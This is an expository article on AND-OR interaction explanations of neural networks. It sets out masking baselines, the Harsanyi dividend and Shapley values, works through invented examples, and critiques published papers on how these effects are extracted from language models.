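# AND-OR interactions: explaining a neural network's output by combinations of input words

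## The question, the masking test and the origins of the method

In the sentence "It is raining cats and dogs", the words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" mean "heavy rain" only in combination. A large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, can often handle such phrases, so its output must depend in some way on the combination. An AND-OR interaction measures this dependence with a number assigned to a group of words, image patches or other parts of an input. The number is the amount by which the group changes the network's output when all its members are present (AND) or when at least one of them is (OR).

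Most of the research comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and people close to it. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) counted more than fifteen papers by the group on interactions within three years, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. The rain example is from *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024; DNNs are deep neural networks). The group's other stock example is "green hand", an expression for a beginner. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT with "he is a green hand in painting means that", and it continued with "he is a beginner or novice in painting". "Green" alone suggests a colour and "hand" a body part. If the two words together make "beginner" likely, it should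 be possible to detect this from the network's output.

### One score, many masked inputs

The method explains a single number, and a language model produces a great many. For a given text it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Shen and colleagues pick one target, here "beginner", and convert its probability p into log odds:

v = log( p / (1 − p) )

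With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.01 gives about −4.6. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. A rise of nine percentage points from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the score, while the same rise from 0.50 to 0.59 adds less than 0.4. Log odds suit a method that adds effects together because they have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which stop at 1.

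Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, let the analyst choose the score, which can also be the raw value that a classifier computes for its target before turning it into a probability. Whichever score is used, the explanation concerns one output on one input. Asking about "novice" instead of "beginner" changes the score to be explained and may lead to different interactions.

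The analyst also has to choose the input variables, the units that the test keeps or removes. In text, these are usually words or phrases. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses words rather than tokens because two language models may split the same word into different tokens. Zhang, Ren and Lou select ten words or phrases from each prompt by hand.

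To find out what a word contributes, the analyst runs the network without it. Deleting the word would shift all the words after it, so the analyst replaces it with a neutral stand-in, called the baseline. This replacement is called masking. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", where a special mask token replaces "green". Shen and colleagues use a padding token, a filler with no meaning of its own. Different baselines can produce different interactions.

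Each variable is either kept or masked, so n variables give 2^n masked inputs. The five words of "he is a green hand" give 32. Ten variables give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, so analysts limit themselves to about ten. The network runs on every masked input, and the method uses only the resulting scores. A satisfactory explanation must reproduce all of them, including the scores for sentences with half their words missing. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) use this as their criterion of faithfulness and criticize earlier explanation methods for not meeting it.

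The criterion is strict, but it tests the model on unusual inputs. A sentence with eight of its ten words masked resembles little in a model's training data. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* acknowledges that zero or average baselines can introduce artificial information, such as grey or black dots in an image, but claims that a mask token avoids this problem in text. That seems optimistic as a general rule, because a token that means "nothing here" to a human reader may not work that way in every model.

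### What one score per word leaves out

The usual way to explain an output is to give every word an importance score. The score with the firmest theoretical basis is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. In a game where coalitions of players earn rewards, it divides the total reward among the individual players. For a sentence, the words are the players and the output score is the reward. If the words of a fully masked sentence are restored one at a time, a word's Shapley value is how much restoring it raises the output score, averaged over all possible orders. The values of all the words add up to the output score of the intact sentence minus that of the fully masked one.

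An example small enough to work out by hand shows the problem. The table gives invented scores for "beginner" in three imaginary networks whose only input variables are "green" and "hand".

| Words kept | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| only "green" | −4.6 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| only "hand" | −4.6 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| both | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Shapley value of each word | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

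Network A responds only to the whole idiom, network B adds up separate contributions from the two words, and network C responds fully to either word alone. Each word's Shapley value is 3.4 in all three networks. In network A, a word contributes nothing if it is added first and 6.8 if it is added second, while in network C it contributes 6.8 if added first and nothing if added second, so the average is the same. But masking "green" would cut the probability of "beginner" from 90% to 1% in network A and to about 23% in network B, and would leave it unchanged in network C.

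Masking one word at a time and recording the drop in the score is simpler but does no better. In network C, this test would give both words an importance of zero, although the score drops sharply when both are masked.

Shapley values are correct, but they compress the effects of groups of words into one number per word. Ren, Li and colleagues restate an old result from game theory that a word's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in the effects of all the groups it belongs to. If the group "raining", "cats", "and", "dogs" has an effect of 4, each of the four words, including "and", receives 1. The group can't be recovered from those shares, whereas interactions list each group's effect separately.

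### Words that count together and words that replace each other

An AND interaction is an effect that a set of words has on the network's output only when all of them are present. The standard example is "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down". Masking any one of these words removes the joint effect. The effect is positive if it makes the target token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

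*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates an OR interaction with the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative needs only one of the two adjectives to classify this one as negative, so the OR effect disappears only when the analyst masks both.

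Real sentences mix these cases. A word may have an effect by itself, as a group of one, and also belong to several larger groups, each with its own effect. The predicted score for a masked input is the sum of the effects of all the groups it triggers.

These examples only illustrate the definitions. Chen and colleagues call theirs a toy example, and "boring and disappointing" is not evidence that any model treats the two adjectives as interchangeable. In many models, each word might well add its own effect. Finding out whether a given network has a large effect for a given group of words requires running it on masked inputs.

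### From cooperative games to a Go-playing network

The method's central quantity is what game theorists now call the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1963. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) explains it as the additional benefit of a group's collaboration, compared with what its members achieve individually or in smaller groups. If one trader earns 3 alone, another earns 2 alone, and the two earn 9 as partners, the dividend of the partnership is 4. For three partners, the dividend is their joint earnings minus what each earns alone and the dividend of each pair. Larger groups follow the same pattern.

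Zhang's group started with a different quantity. In *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) treated a group of words as a single player and defined the interaction as the surplus of its Shapley value over the sum of its members' separate values. Helpful and harmful combinations inside a group can cancel out in such a sum, so they divided the group into coalitions to maximise the total reward, then to minimise it, and took the difference between the two totals as the strength of interaction. For sentences, they considered only runs of neighbouring words to keep the calculation manageable. This method gives one number for how strongly the words in a group interact, but does not identify which subsets do so.

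Ren, Li and colleagues introduced the list in a paper first posted in 2021 and published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They gave every possible group of variables its own Harsanyi dividend and interpreted each dividend as an AND relationship. They proved that the triggered dividends add up exactly to the network's score on each of the 2^n masked inputs. They also described the result as a causal graph, which represents how the network's input causes its output, not what causes what in the world that the data describe.

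The exact match is weak support for the method because the proof holds for any network, trained or untrained. Li and Zhang (2023) raised this objection to their own group's work in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, writing that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum and represents nothing the network has learned. They therefore looked for properties that the algebra does not guarantee. For instance, only a few effects should be large, and the same groups should recur on other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task. Most of the later evidence for the method is of this kind.

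In April 2023, Shen and colleagues applied the AND-only account to OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The OR interaction appeared the same month in a technical note by Li and Zhang, who present the note as a summary of techniques from a then anonymous paper on the board game Go. The OR step may have appeared earlier, since a previous paper by Li and Zhang credits an appendix of the preprint by Ren, Li and colleagues with it as well. The full Go study followed in October. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examined the part of the Go program KataGo that estimates who is winning, using the stones as input variables and the log odds of a white victory as the score.

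Zhou and colleagues added OR because they expected Go to involve more complex logic than most applications. AND effects alone can also represent an OR, but they need more entries. To represent "either word is enough", an AND-only explanation assigns the full effect to each word, then a negative effect of the same size to the pair to cancel the double counting. This takes three entries, where a single OR entry would do. Chen and colleagues later gave an example of a small logical formula that takes six entries with AND alone and four with both kinds of interaction. Adding OR therefore makes the description shorter, but it also means that the same scores can be described in more than one way.

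Go also provides a check on masking. Empty points are an ordinary part of the game, so removing a stone should be a very clean way to represent its absence. Even so, the estimates shifted when one colour had far more stones than the other. The Go paper attributes this to training on real games, in which the two sides have similar numbers of stones. A baseline that is natural for each variable can therefore still produce combinations that rarely appeared in the network's training data.

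### The whole network, seen from outside

Mechanistic interpretability, another line of research, studies a network's individual neurons and circuits. A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out a task. One well-known study describes a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Calculating interactions requires only the network's scores on the masked inputs, not access to its internal components, so two networks with entirely different components but identical scores would have identical AND effects.

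Zhang, Ren and Lou regard this as an advantage. The patterns they study belong to the entire network and recur across inputs and models, while individual neurons, they write, do not transfer in a similar way. They suggest that interactions may therefore be the more fundamental aspect of what a network represents. The argument is weaker than it looks because some of the advantage comes from describing different networks in the same words, and would exist even if their internal workings had little in common. Two language models can receive the same sentence, so the group "green", "hand" means the same thing in both and its effects are easy to compare, whereas neuron 500 in one model has no designated counterpart in another.

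This level of description also has a more practical justification. Shen and colleagues want explanations for high-stakes uses to consist of patterns that people can count, check against the network's scores, and blame for its errors. A list of word groups with signed effects meets that demand better than a map of activations, at least for a reader who wants to know which words in a prompt led to a wrong answer.

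A large effect for "green" and "hand" shows that the score for "beginner" depends on the two words jointly, in this sentence and with this baseline. It does not identify the layer in which the network combines them, or the components that do it. A network that had memorised the idiom and one that had inferred it from related expressions could produce the same scores. Interactions computed from intermediate layers can narrow the search somewhat, but they too describe what a layer's output depends on, not how the layer computes it. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge a similar limit, writing that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation of a network's patterns and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" that the network models.

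## How AND and OR effects are defined

The AND effect of a group of words is the part of its score that the smaller groups inside it leave unexplained. For a single word, it is the score with only that word kept, minus the score of the fully masked sentence. For a pair, the analyst takes the score with both words kept, subtracts the score for each word kept alone, and adds back the fully masked score, which the two subtractions have removed once too often. Larger groups continue this pattern of alternating signs. If x_L is the masked input that keeps only the words in L, and v is the output score, then

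I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(x_L), summed over all L ⊆ S

Here S is the group, |S| is the number of words in it, and L runs through all its subgroups, from the empty group (written ∅) to S. The score for L is added if L leaves out an even number of the words in S and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number. The effect of a group of k words therefore combines 2^k scores. This effect is the Harsanyi dividend, which *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) calls by its name from combinatorics, the Möbius transform.

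Li and Zhang's technical note mistakenly has v(S) instead of v(L) in the definition, and the same misprint appears later in the note. Taken literally, the misprinted formula would make every effect zero, because the sum would add and subtract the same score equally often.

The pair formula distinguishes the three imaginary networks in which "green" and "hand" each had a Shapley value of 3.4. The AND effect of the pair is 6.8 in network A, which responds only to the whole idiom; 0 in network B, which adds up separate contributions; and −6.8 in network C, where either word is enough.

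### A worked example

Suppose a network scores film reviews, giving higher scores to more positive reviews. The table gives invented scores for the phrase "not very good" and the AND effects calculated from them.

| Words kept | Score | AND effect of these words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "very" | −0.5 | 0 |
| "not", "good" | −1.5 | −3 |
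| "very", "good" | 3 | 1 |
| all three | −0.9 | −0.4 |

For "not" and "good", the calculation is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. For all three words, the calculation is the full score minus the three pair scores plus the three single-word scores minus the fully masked score: −0.9 − (−0.5 − 1.5 + 3) + (−0.5 + 0 + 2) − 0 = −0.4.

Adding the effects that an input triggers recovers its score. An input that keeps "not" and "good" triggers the effects of "not", "good" and the pair, so its score is −0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5. An input that keeps "very" and "good" has a score of 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

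The effect of −0.4 measures how much "not" reduces the increase from adding "very". Without "not", adding "very" raises the score of "good" by 1, from 2 to 3. With "not", it raises the score by only 0.6, from −1.5 to −0.9. The three-word effect is the second increase minus the first. It isn't the contribution of the whole phrase, which is −0.9, and it doesn't mean that the network has stored "not very good" as a unit. When a word is added to any group, the effect of the enlarged group equals the original group's effect with that word always kept, minus the original group's effect with that word always masked. Ren and colleagues call this the recursive axiom. In general, a high-order AND effect is a correction to the score predicted from the smaller groups, and it comes close to the contribution of a whole phrase only if the smaller groups have almost no effects of their own.

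### Why the triggered effects add up to the score

A masked input x_T triggers the AND interaction of a group S if it keeps every word in S, that is, if S ⊆ T. Universal matching means the triggered effects add up to v(x_T) for every T.

For the input that keeps "very" and "good", the four triggered effects are:

- empty group: v(∅)
- "very": v(very) − v(∅)
- "good": v(good) − v(∅)
- both words: v(very, good) − v(very) − v(good) + v(∅)

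Everything cancels except v(very, good). The same happens for any group of words T. If L lacks at least one word of T, the score v(x_L) appears in the effect of every group S that contains L and lies inside T. We can choose one missing word and pair the groups S that differ only in whether they contain it. The sizes of the two groups in each pair differ by one, so v(x_L) has opposite signs in their effects and cancels. Only v(x_T) remains, because it has no missing word. The published proofs do the same with binomial coefficients. If L lacks k words of T, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k is zero.

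Ren and colleagues also prove that no other set of AND effects can match all the scores. The fully masked input triggers only the empty group, so that group's effect must be v(x_∅). An input with one word kept triggers the empty group and that word, which fixes the word's effect. Each larger group, taken in order of size, adds one equation with one unknown, because the effects of all its subgroups are already known.

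Papers differ in how they treat the empty group. The technical note counts the fully masked score as an effect like any other, while the appendix of *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* makes it a separate constant and sums only over non-empty groups. The main text of the same paper adds the constant but doesn't exclude the empty group from the sum, which would count the fully masked score twice. The double counting wouldn't matter in the invented example, where that score is 0, but it nearly always would with log odds, which are 0 only when the probability is exactly one half.

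### The OR effect

A masked input triggers an OR interaction if it keeps at least one word of the group, or in symbols if S ∩ T is not empty. For a non-empty group, the formula for the effect is

I_or(S) = − Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(x_(N∖L)), summed over all L ⊆ S

N is the set of all input variables, and N∖L is the set of those outside L. The analyst now masks the words in L and leaves the rest of the sentence in place.

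In another example with invented numbers, "boring" and "disappointing" are the only input variables. The score is 0 when both words are masked and −2 when either or both are present. Describing these scores takes three AND effects, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, but only one OR effect. The OR formula gives the pair −(0 + 2 + 2 − 2) = −2 and gives each single word 0, because masking one word of the intact sentence doesn't change the score.

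One OR term can replace many AND terms, and the number grows quickly with the size of the group. Let zᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. Then 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z_d) equals 1 if at least one of the d words is present, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it out produces one AND term for every non-empty subgroup, positive for odd sizes and negative for even ones. A pure OR of d words therefore needs 2^d − 1 AND terms of equal absolute size, which is 7 terms for three words and 1,023 for ten. A pure AND of d words needs just as many OR terms, so neither kind is more compact in general.

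The OR formula looks less arbitrary if masked words are counted as present and kept words as absent. An AND interaction then occurs only when every word in the group is masked, which is exactly when an OR interaction disappears. Chen and colleagues describe this as treating the baseline as the variable's presence and the original word as its masked state. The minus sign in the formula makes the interaction an amount that is lost, rather than added, when the whole group is masked.

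This exchange also gives a short proof that OR effects match every score. Let w be the score after relabelling, so that w(x_T) = v(x_(N∖T)). By the result for AND effects, v(x_T) is the sum of w's AND effects over all groups made up only of masked words. For the fully masked sentence, the sum covers every group. So v(x_T) − v(x_∅) is minus the sum of w's AND effects over the groups with at least one kept word. With the sign reversed, these effects are the OR effects that x_T triggers, so v(x_T) equals v(x_∅) plus the triggered OR effects. Uniqueness carries over because the relabelling can be undone. The appendices of the published papers give a longer proof of the same result, checking four separate cases.

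### Two exact lists for one set of scores

Both formulas apply to any set of scores, including the invented ones for "not very good". The AND effects alone reproduce all eight scores, and so do the OR effects alone.

| Group | AND effects alone | OR effects alone |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| "very" | 0 | 0.6 |
| "good" | 2 | −0.4 |
| "not", "very" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "not", "good" | −3 | 3.4 |
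| "very", "good" | 1 | −0.6 |
| all three | −0.4 | −0.4 |

"Good" and the pair "very", "good" each have a positive effect in one list and a negative effect in the other. Both lists are correct, because AND and OR effects measure different changes in the score. The AND effect of a single word is the change when the analyst restores it to an otherwise blank sentence. Restoring "good" this way raises the score from 0 to 2. The word's OR effect is the change when the analyst restores it to an otherwise intact sentence. Restoring "good" to complete "not very good" lowers the score from −0.5 to −0.9.

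One list determines the other. If a group has an odd number of words, its OR effect is the sum of the AND effects of all groups that contain it. If it has an even number, the sign of that sum is reversed. For "not" and "good", the OR effect is −(−3 − 0.4) = 3.4.

The effects are unique only once the analyst has chosen to describe the scores entirely with AND effects or entirely with OR effects, and the scores don't determine that choice. The two lists also depend on different inputs. Every AND effect uses the score of the fully masked sentence, which is probably the strangest input for a language model, while the OR effects of small groups use only nearly intact sentences. Anyone who distrusts heavily masked text may therefore prefer OR effects, although the advantage is less clear when both kinds are used.

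The current logical model, as Zhang and colleagues define it, uses both AND and OR effects. The analyst divides each score v(x_T) into an AND part and an OR part, then applies the AND formula to the AND part and the OR formula to the OR part. Chen and colleagues point out that the sum of the effects matches the scores however the analyst divides them, so the mixed description isn't unique until an extraction method selects one.

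An OR effect is good evidence that words are substitutable only if there is an independent reason to choose OR for that part of the score. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* interprets OR effects as redundant or substitutable evidence, which fits "boring" and "disappointing" but not "not" and "good", which have an OR effect of 3.4 even though they aren't substitutes. That effect arises because OR effects have to describe a negation that AND effects describe more simply.

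### What the axioms guarantee

Li and Zhang list seven axioms for the AND effect, properties that a reasonable measure of interaction should have, and Ren and colleagues prove that the effect satisfies them. The efficiency axiom is universal matching for the intact input, and the recursive axiom was described earlier. Under the symmetry axiom, two words that change the score identically in every context have identical effects in combination with any other words. Under the anonymity axiom, renumbering the variables does not change the effects.

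The linearity axiom matters more in practice because it lets the analyst divide a score into an AND part and an OR part. Under this axiom, if one score is the sum of two others on every masked input, its effects are the sums of their effects. But linearity doesn't extend to a change of scale, such as from odds to log-odds, so two words may interact on one scale and not on the other in the same network. Suppose that "very" always doubles the odds of some target token and "good" always triples them. If the odds are 1 with both words masked, they are 2 with only "very" present, 3 with only "good" present and 6 with both, so the pair has an AND effect of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On the log-odds scale, doubling and tripling are additions, so the pair's effect is exactly 0.

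Under the dummy axiom, a word that adds the same amount whatever else is present has no interactions with other words. This is true, but the papers state the axiom too broadly. Their wording covers every group S to which the word might be added, including the empty one, so it would also set the word's own single effect to 0. The proof works only for non-empty groups, and limiting the conclusion to those fixes the problem. The stated condition also forces the fully masked score to be 0, which can be avoided by requiring only a constant difference between the scores with and without the word. These errors don't affect the rest of the theory.

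The interaction distribution axiom comes closest to a test. It concerns an artificial function that returns a number c if all the words in a chosen group are present, and 0 otherwise. The AND formula assigns c to that group and nothing to any other, so it recovers the AND pattern. Applied to an OR pattern over ten words, the same formula returns 1,023 effects. The axiom shows that the formula can recover AND patterns, but not whether a trained network contains them.

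### From groups back to single words

A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output score when that word is restored to a masked sentence, with the words restored in random order. An AND effect enters the score when the last word of its group is restored, and an OR effect enters when the first is. Each word in a group is equally likely to be first or last, so on average each receives an equal share of the group's effects. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng et al., 2023) therefore gives the Shapley value as the sum of I_and(S)/|S| and I_or(S)/|S| over all groups S that contain the word.

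With the AND effects of the invented example, the three words receive:

- "good": 2 − 3/2 + 1/2 − 0.4/3 = 0.87
- "very": 0 + 1/2 − 0.4/3 = 0.37
- "not": −0.5 − 3/2 − 0.4/3 = −2.13

Apart from rounding, the three Shapley values add up to −0.9, the score of the whole phrase. The OR effects in the other column give the same three values. Because the Shapley value doesn't depend on the choice between AND and OR, it is more robust than the interactions, but it is also less informative. In this case it hides the most important effect, the −3, by splitting it evenly between "not" and "good", which leaves "good" with a mildly positive value.

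The Banzhaf value, another measure of a single word's importance, averages the word's contribution over all sets of other words with equal weight. It is also a sum of shares, but each word receives 1/2^(|S|−1) of the effect of a group S. In a group of three, each word receives a quarter, so the shares add up to only three quarters of the effect.

Game theory also has indices for groups, which also summarize the AND effects. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, treats a group as a single player. It adds the group's own AND effect, half of every AND effect that involves the group and one additional word, a third of every effect that involves the group and two additional words, and so on. For "not" and "good", this gives −3 − 0.4/2 = −3.2.

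The analyst chooses a maximum group size k for the Shapley-Taylor index. Groups smaller than k keep their AND effects, and the index divides the effect of each group larger than k equally among its subgroups of size k. With k = 2, the −0.4 of the three-word group is split equally among its three pairs, so the value for the pair "not" and "good" is −3.13. The values of the single words and pairs then add up to −0.9. The index gives the Shapley values when k is 1 and the AND effects when k equals the number of input variables.

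### The credit of a phrase

An analyst can treat "very good" as two input variables or merge it into one. As separate variables, "very" and "good" have Shapley values that add up to 1.23. As a merged variable, the phrase adds 3 if the analyst restores it first and −0.4 if the analyst restores "not" first, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.30. The scores are the same in both cases, but the Shapley values differ because the effect of −0.4 is split equally among three variables when the words are separate and between two when they are merged. "Very" and "good" together receive two thirds of it in the first case and half in the second. The same issue arises with tokens in language models, since "raining" may be one variable or two ("rain" and "-ing").

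Zheng and colleagues propose a separate measure of a phrase's credit, which counts only the interactions that contain the whole phrase. The phrase gets a share of each interaction's effect in proportion to its number of words. "Very good" therefore gets all of its own pair effect of 1 and two thirds of the three-word effect of −0.4, for a total of 0.73. The separate credits of "very" and "good" add up to 0.50 more than this because they also include effects from interactions that contain "good" but not "very". These are the effect of 2 for "good" alone and half of the −3 effect that "good" has with "not".

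They conclude that a phrase and its words receive conflicting credit because some interactions cover only part of the phrase. This is true of their own measure, where a large gap is a useful sign that the words also act separately. If a network used the words only as a unit, no such interactions would exist and the two credits would agree. But the explanation doesn't account for the conflict between ordinary Shapley values. The gap between 1.23 and 1.30 comes entirely from the three-word interaction, which covers the whole phrase.

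### Exact matching holds for any table of scores

The proof of universal matching uses only a table with one score for each of the 2^n masked inputs, so it covers untrained networks as well as trained ones, and even scores that don't come from a network. For example, someone could roll a die eight times and write the results next to the eight masked versions of "not very good". Suppose the rolls are 3 for no words, 6, 1 and 4 for "not", "very" and "good", 2 for "not very", 5 for "not good", 6 for "very good" and 1 for the whole phrase. In the same order, the AND effects are 3, 3, −2, 1, −2, −2, 4 and −4, which add up to 1, the score of the whole phrase. The effects also reproduce the other seven rolls, so they contain the same information as the original eight numbers.

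So universal matching alone is not evidence about what a network has learned. Neither is uniqueness, since the effects computed from the dice rolls are also unique, nor are the axioms, which hold for every table. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* goes directly from the theorem to the view that interactions are "the detailed inference patterns that constitute the LLM's internal logic". The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, so the paper's case has to rest on its later measurement of how few effects are large.

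Experiments that confirm the match need the same caution. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), compares the scores of language models with those of their logical models on all masked inputs and finds errors concentrated around zero. If a logical model contains the complete set of effects, the scores must match unless there is a mistake, so this result only checks the arithmetic and the code. It can be evidence about the language model only if the logical model has far fewer effects than the table has scores. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* makes this stronger argument, inferring faithfulness from a close match with few interactions.

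The identity guarantees that the complete list of effects matches the scores exactly, so any error in a shortened list comes from the effects the analyst left out, and the analyst can measure it. A description that failed to match the scores would be wrong, but as Chen and colleagues note, universal matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

If anything distinguishes a network's scores from random ones, it is how many of the effects are close to zero. When scores vary independently, the AND effect of a group of k words varies 2^(k/2) times as widely as the scores themselves, by a calculation that Chen and colleagues use for random noise. For ten words that is a factor of 32, so large groups in a random table would have very large effects.

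## How the effects are extracted from a language model

The AND and OR formulas turn a table of scores into effects, but only after someone has decided which part of each score to explain with AND and which with OR. Extraction means producing the table and making that decision. The steps are much the same in every study:

1. Choose the input variables. The analyst picks about ten words or phrases from the prompt and leaves the others in place as fixed context.
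2. Fix the target token. Its log odds are the output score.
3. Choose a baseline. In a language model this is an embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents a token. If a word consists of several tokens, the analyst replaces all of them.
4. Run the model on all 2^n masked prompts. Chen and colleagues go through an example with "A stitch in time saves nine", whose six tokens give 64 prompts.
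5. Record the target's log odds for each prompt.
6. Solve for the AND-OR split and calculate the effects.
7. Apply a threshold and keep only the salient interactions.
8. Check how well the remaining effects reproduce the scores.

The running time is modest when there are few variables. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 47 seconds per prompt for a pair of models, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so explaining a second target requires only solving step 6 again, with no further runs.

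The meaning of an effect's sign depends on the target. In their main text, Chen and colleagues use the model's most probable next word, although their appendix describes using the word that actually comes next in the passage. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, so a positive effect favours that answer even if the model gives a different one.

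### More effects than scores

Ten input variables give 1,024 scores but 2,047 unknowns: 1,023 possible AND effects, 1,023 possible OR effects, and a constant for the fully masked prompt. In general, n variables give 2^n scores and about 2^(n+1) unknowns, so infinitely many lists of effects match the scores exactly.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five variables, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if masked:

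f = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅)

As written, the function has three AND interactions and one OR interaction. Because "x₄ or x₅" equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅, six AND interactions alone describe the same function. It can also be described using only OR interactions, which takes ten.

| Description | Number of effects | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|
| AND and OR | 4 | 4 |
| AND only | 6 | 6 |
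| OR only | 10 | 14 |

All three descriptions give the same 32 scores. In this example, the formula shows which description its inventors intended, but a language model comes with no such formula.

AND and OR interactions of a single word both require that word to be present, so the analyst cannot distinguish them with any masked prompt. An effect of 2 could be 2 for AND and 0 for OR, or 1 for each. This is harmless if the analyst adds the two together. Otherwise, a single-word effect just above the salience threshold can disappear because each half falls below it.

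### Choosing the split

Li and Zhang divide each score in half and let an adjustable number move part of it from one side to the other:

v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

There is one γ_T for every masked input (Li and Zhang call it p). It cancels when the two parts are added, so it doesn't affect the match. The method chooses the γ values that minimise the sum of the absolute effects:

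Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)|, summed over all groups S

Li and Zhang start with every γ at zero. Chen and colleagues use gradient descent, which changes the γ values in small steps that reduce the sum. They justify reducing the sum with Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful.

The invented scores for "boring" and "disappointing" show how this works. The score was 0 with both words masked and −2 otherwise.

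| Split | AND effects of the two words and the pair | OR effect of the pair | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything to AND | −2, −2, +2 | 0 | 6 |
| half to each (γ = 0) | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | 4 |
| everything to OR | 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 2 |

Between the second row and the third, γ rises from 0 to 1 for the three inputs that keep at least one word. This changes the AND part of their scores to −1 + 1 = 0 and the OR part to −1 − 1 = −2.

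The penalty tends to produce short lists because shrinking an effect by a given amount lowers the penalty equally whether the effect is small or large. Reducing an effect from 0.1 to 0 lowers it as much as reducing one from 2.1 to 2.0. A sum-of-squares penalty would fall by 0.01 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so the method would shrink the large effects and leave many small ones. Statisticians use the same penalty, called LASSO, to select a few useful predictors from many.

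The penalty alone does not guarantee that only a few effects are non-zero. By a standard result on problems of this type, some optimal list always has no more non-zero effects than there are scores, but for ten words that still allows 1,024. If only a few dozen effects are large, that is due to the scores as well as the penalty.

Two published formulas for the OR part contain errors, so anyone who implements the method should derive that part from the definitions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives an expanded formula that uses the score with only the words in T kept, where it should use the score with those words masked. An appendix by Chen and colleagues uses the right score but pairs it with the γ of a different masked input.

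### Where the penalty cannot decide

The intact prompt triggers every interaction, so the non-empty effects must add up to its score minus the fully masked score. Their absolute values add up to at least the size of that difference, and to exactly that if all the effects have the same sign. The penalty therefore discourages effects that cancel each other, but a long list without cancellation can have as low a penalty as a short one.

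In the imaginary network B, "green" and "hand" each add 3.4 to the score independently. An AND effect of 3.4 and an OR effect of 3.4 for the pair would produce the same scores, because one word alone triggers only the OR effect and the two words together trigger both effects. Either way, there are two effects that total 6.8, but the separate word effects describe two unrelated words, while the AND and OR effects describe an idiom whose words are also substitutes for each other.

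The phrase "not very good" has the same problem. Its AND effects from the earlier example have a total of 6.9, and no split of those scores has a lower one. But another list does equally well:

| Interaction | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 0 |
| "not" AND "good" | −3 | −1 |
| "not" OR "good" | 0 | 2 |
| "very" AND "good" | 1 | 1 |
| all three (AND) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
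| Sum of absolute effects | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Both lists have five non-zero effects and reproduce all eight scores. In the first, "good" raises the score and "not" reverses the increase. In the second, the presence of at least one of the two words raises the score by 2, "not" lowers it by 2.5, and the two together lower it by a further 1. The method gives no reason to choose the first list, although most readers would find it more sensible. Blends of the two lists also have a total of 6.9.

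Repeated extraction from the same model can give different lists. The sum of absolute effects is a convex function of the γ values, so any local minimum (a solution that no small change can improve) is as good as the best one. The differences must therefore come from ties like those above, or from runs that stopped before reaching the minimum. Chen and colleagues instead attribute them to local minima. As they note, the effects match the scores even if the optimisation falls short, so checking the match can't detect a poor split.

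### The error allowance

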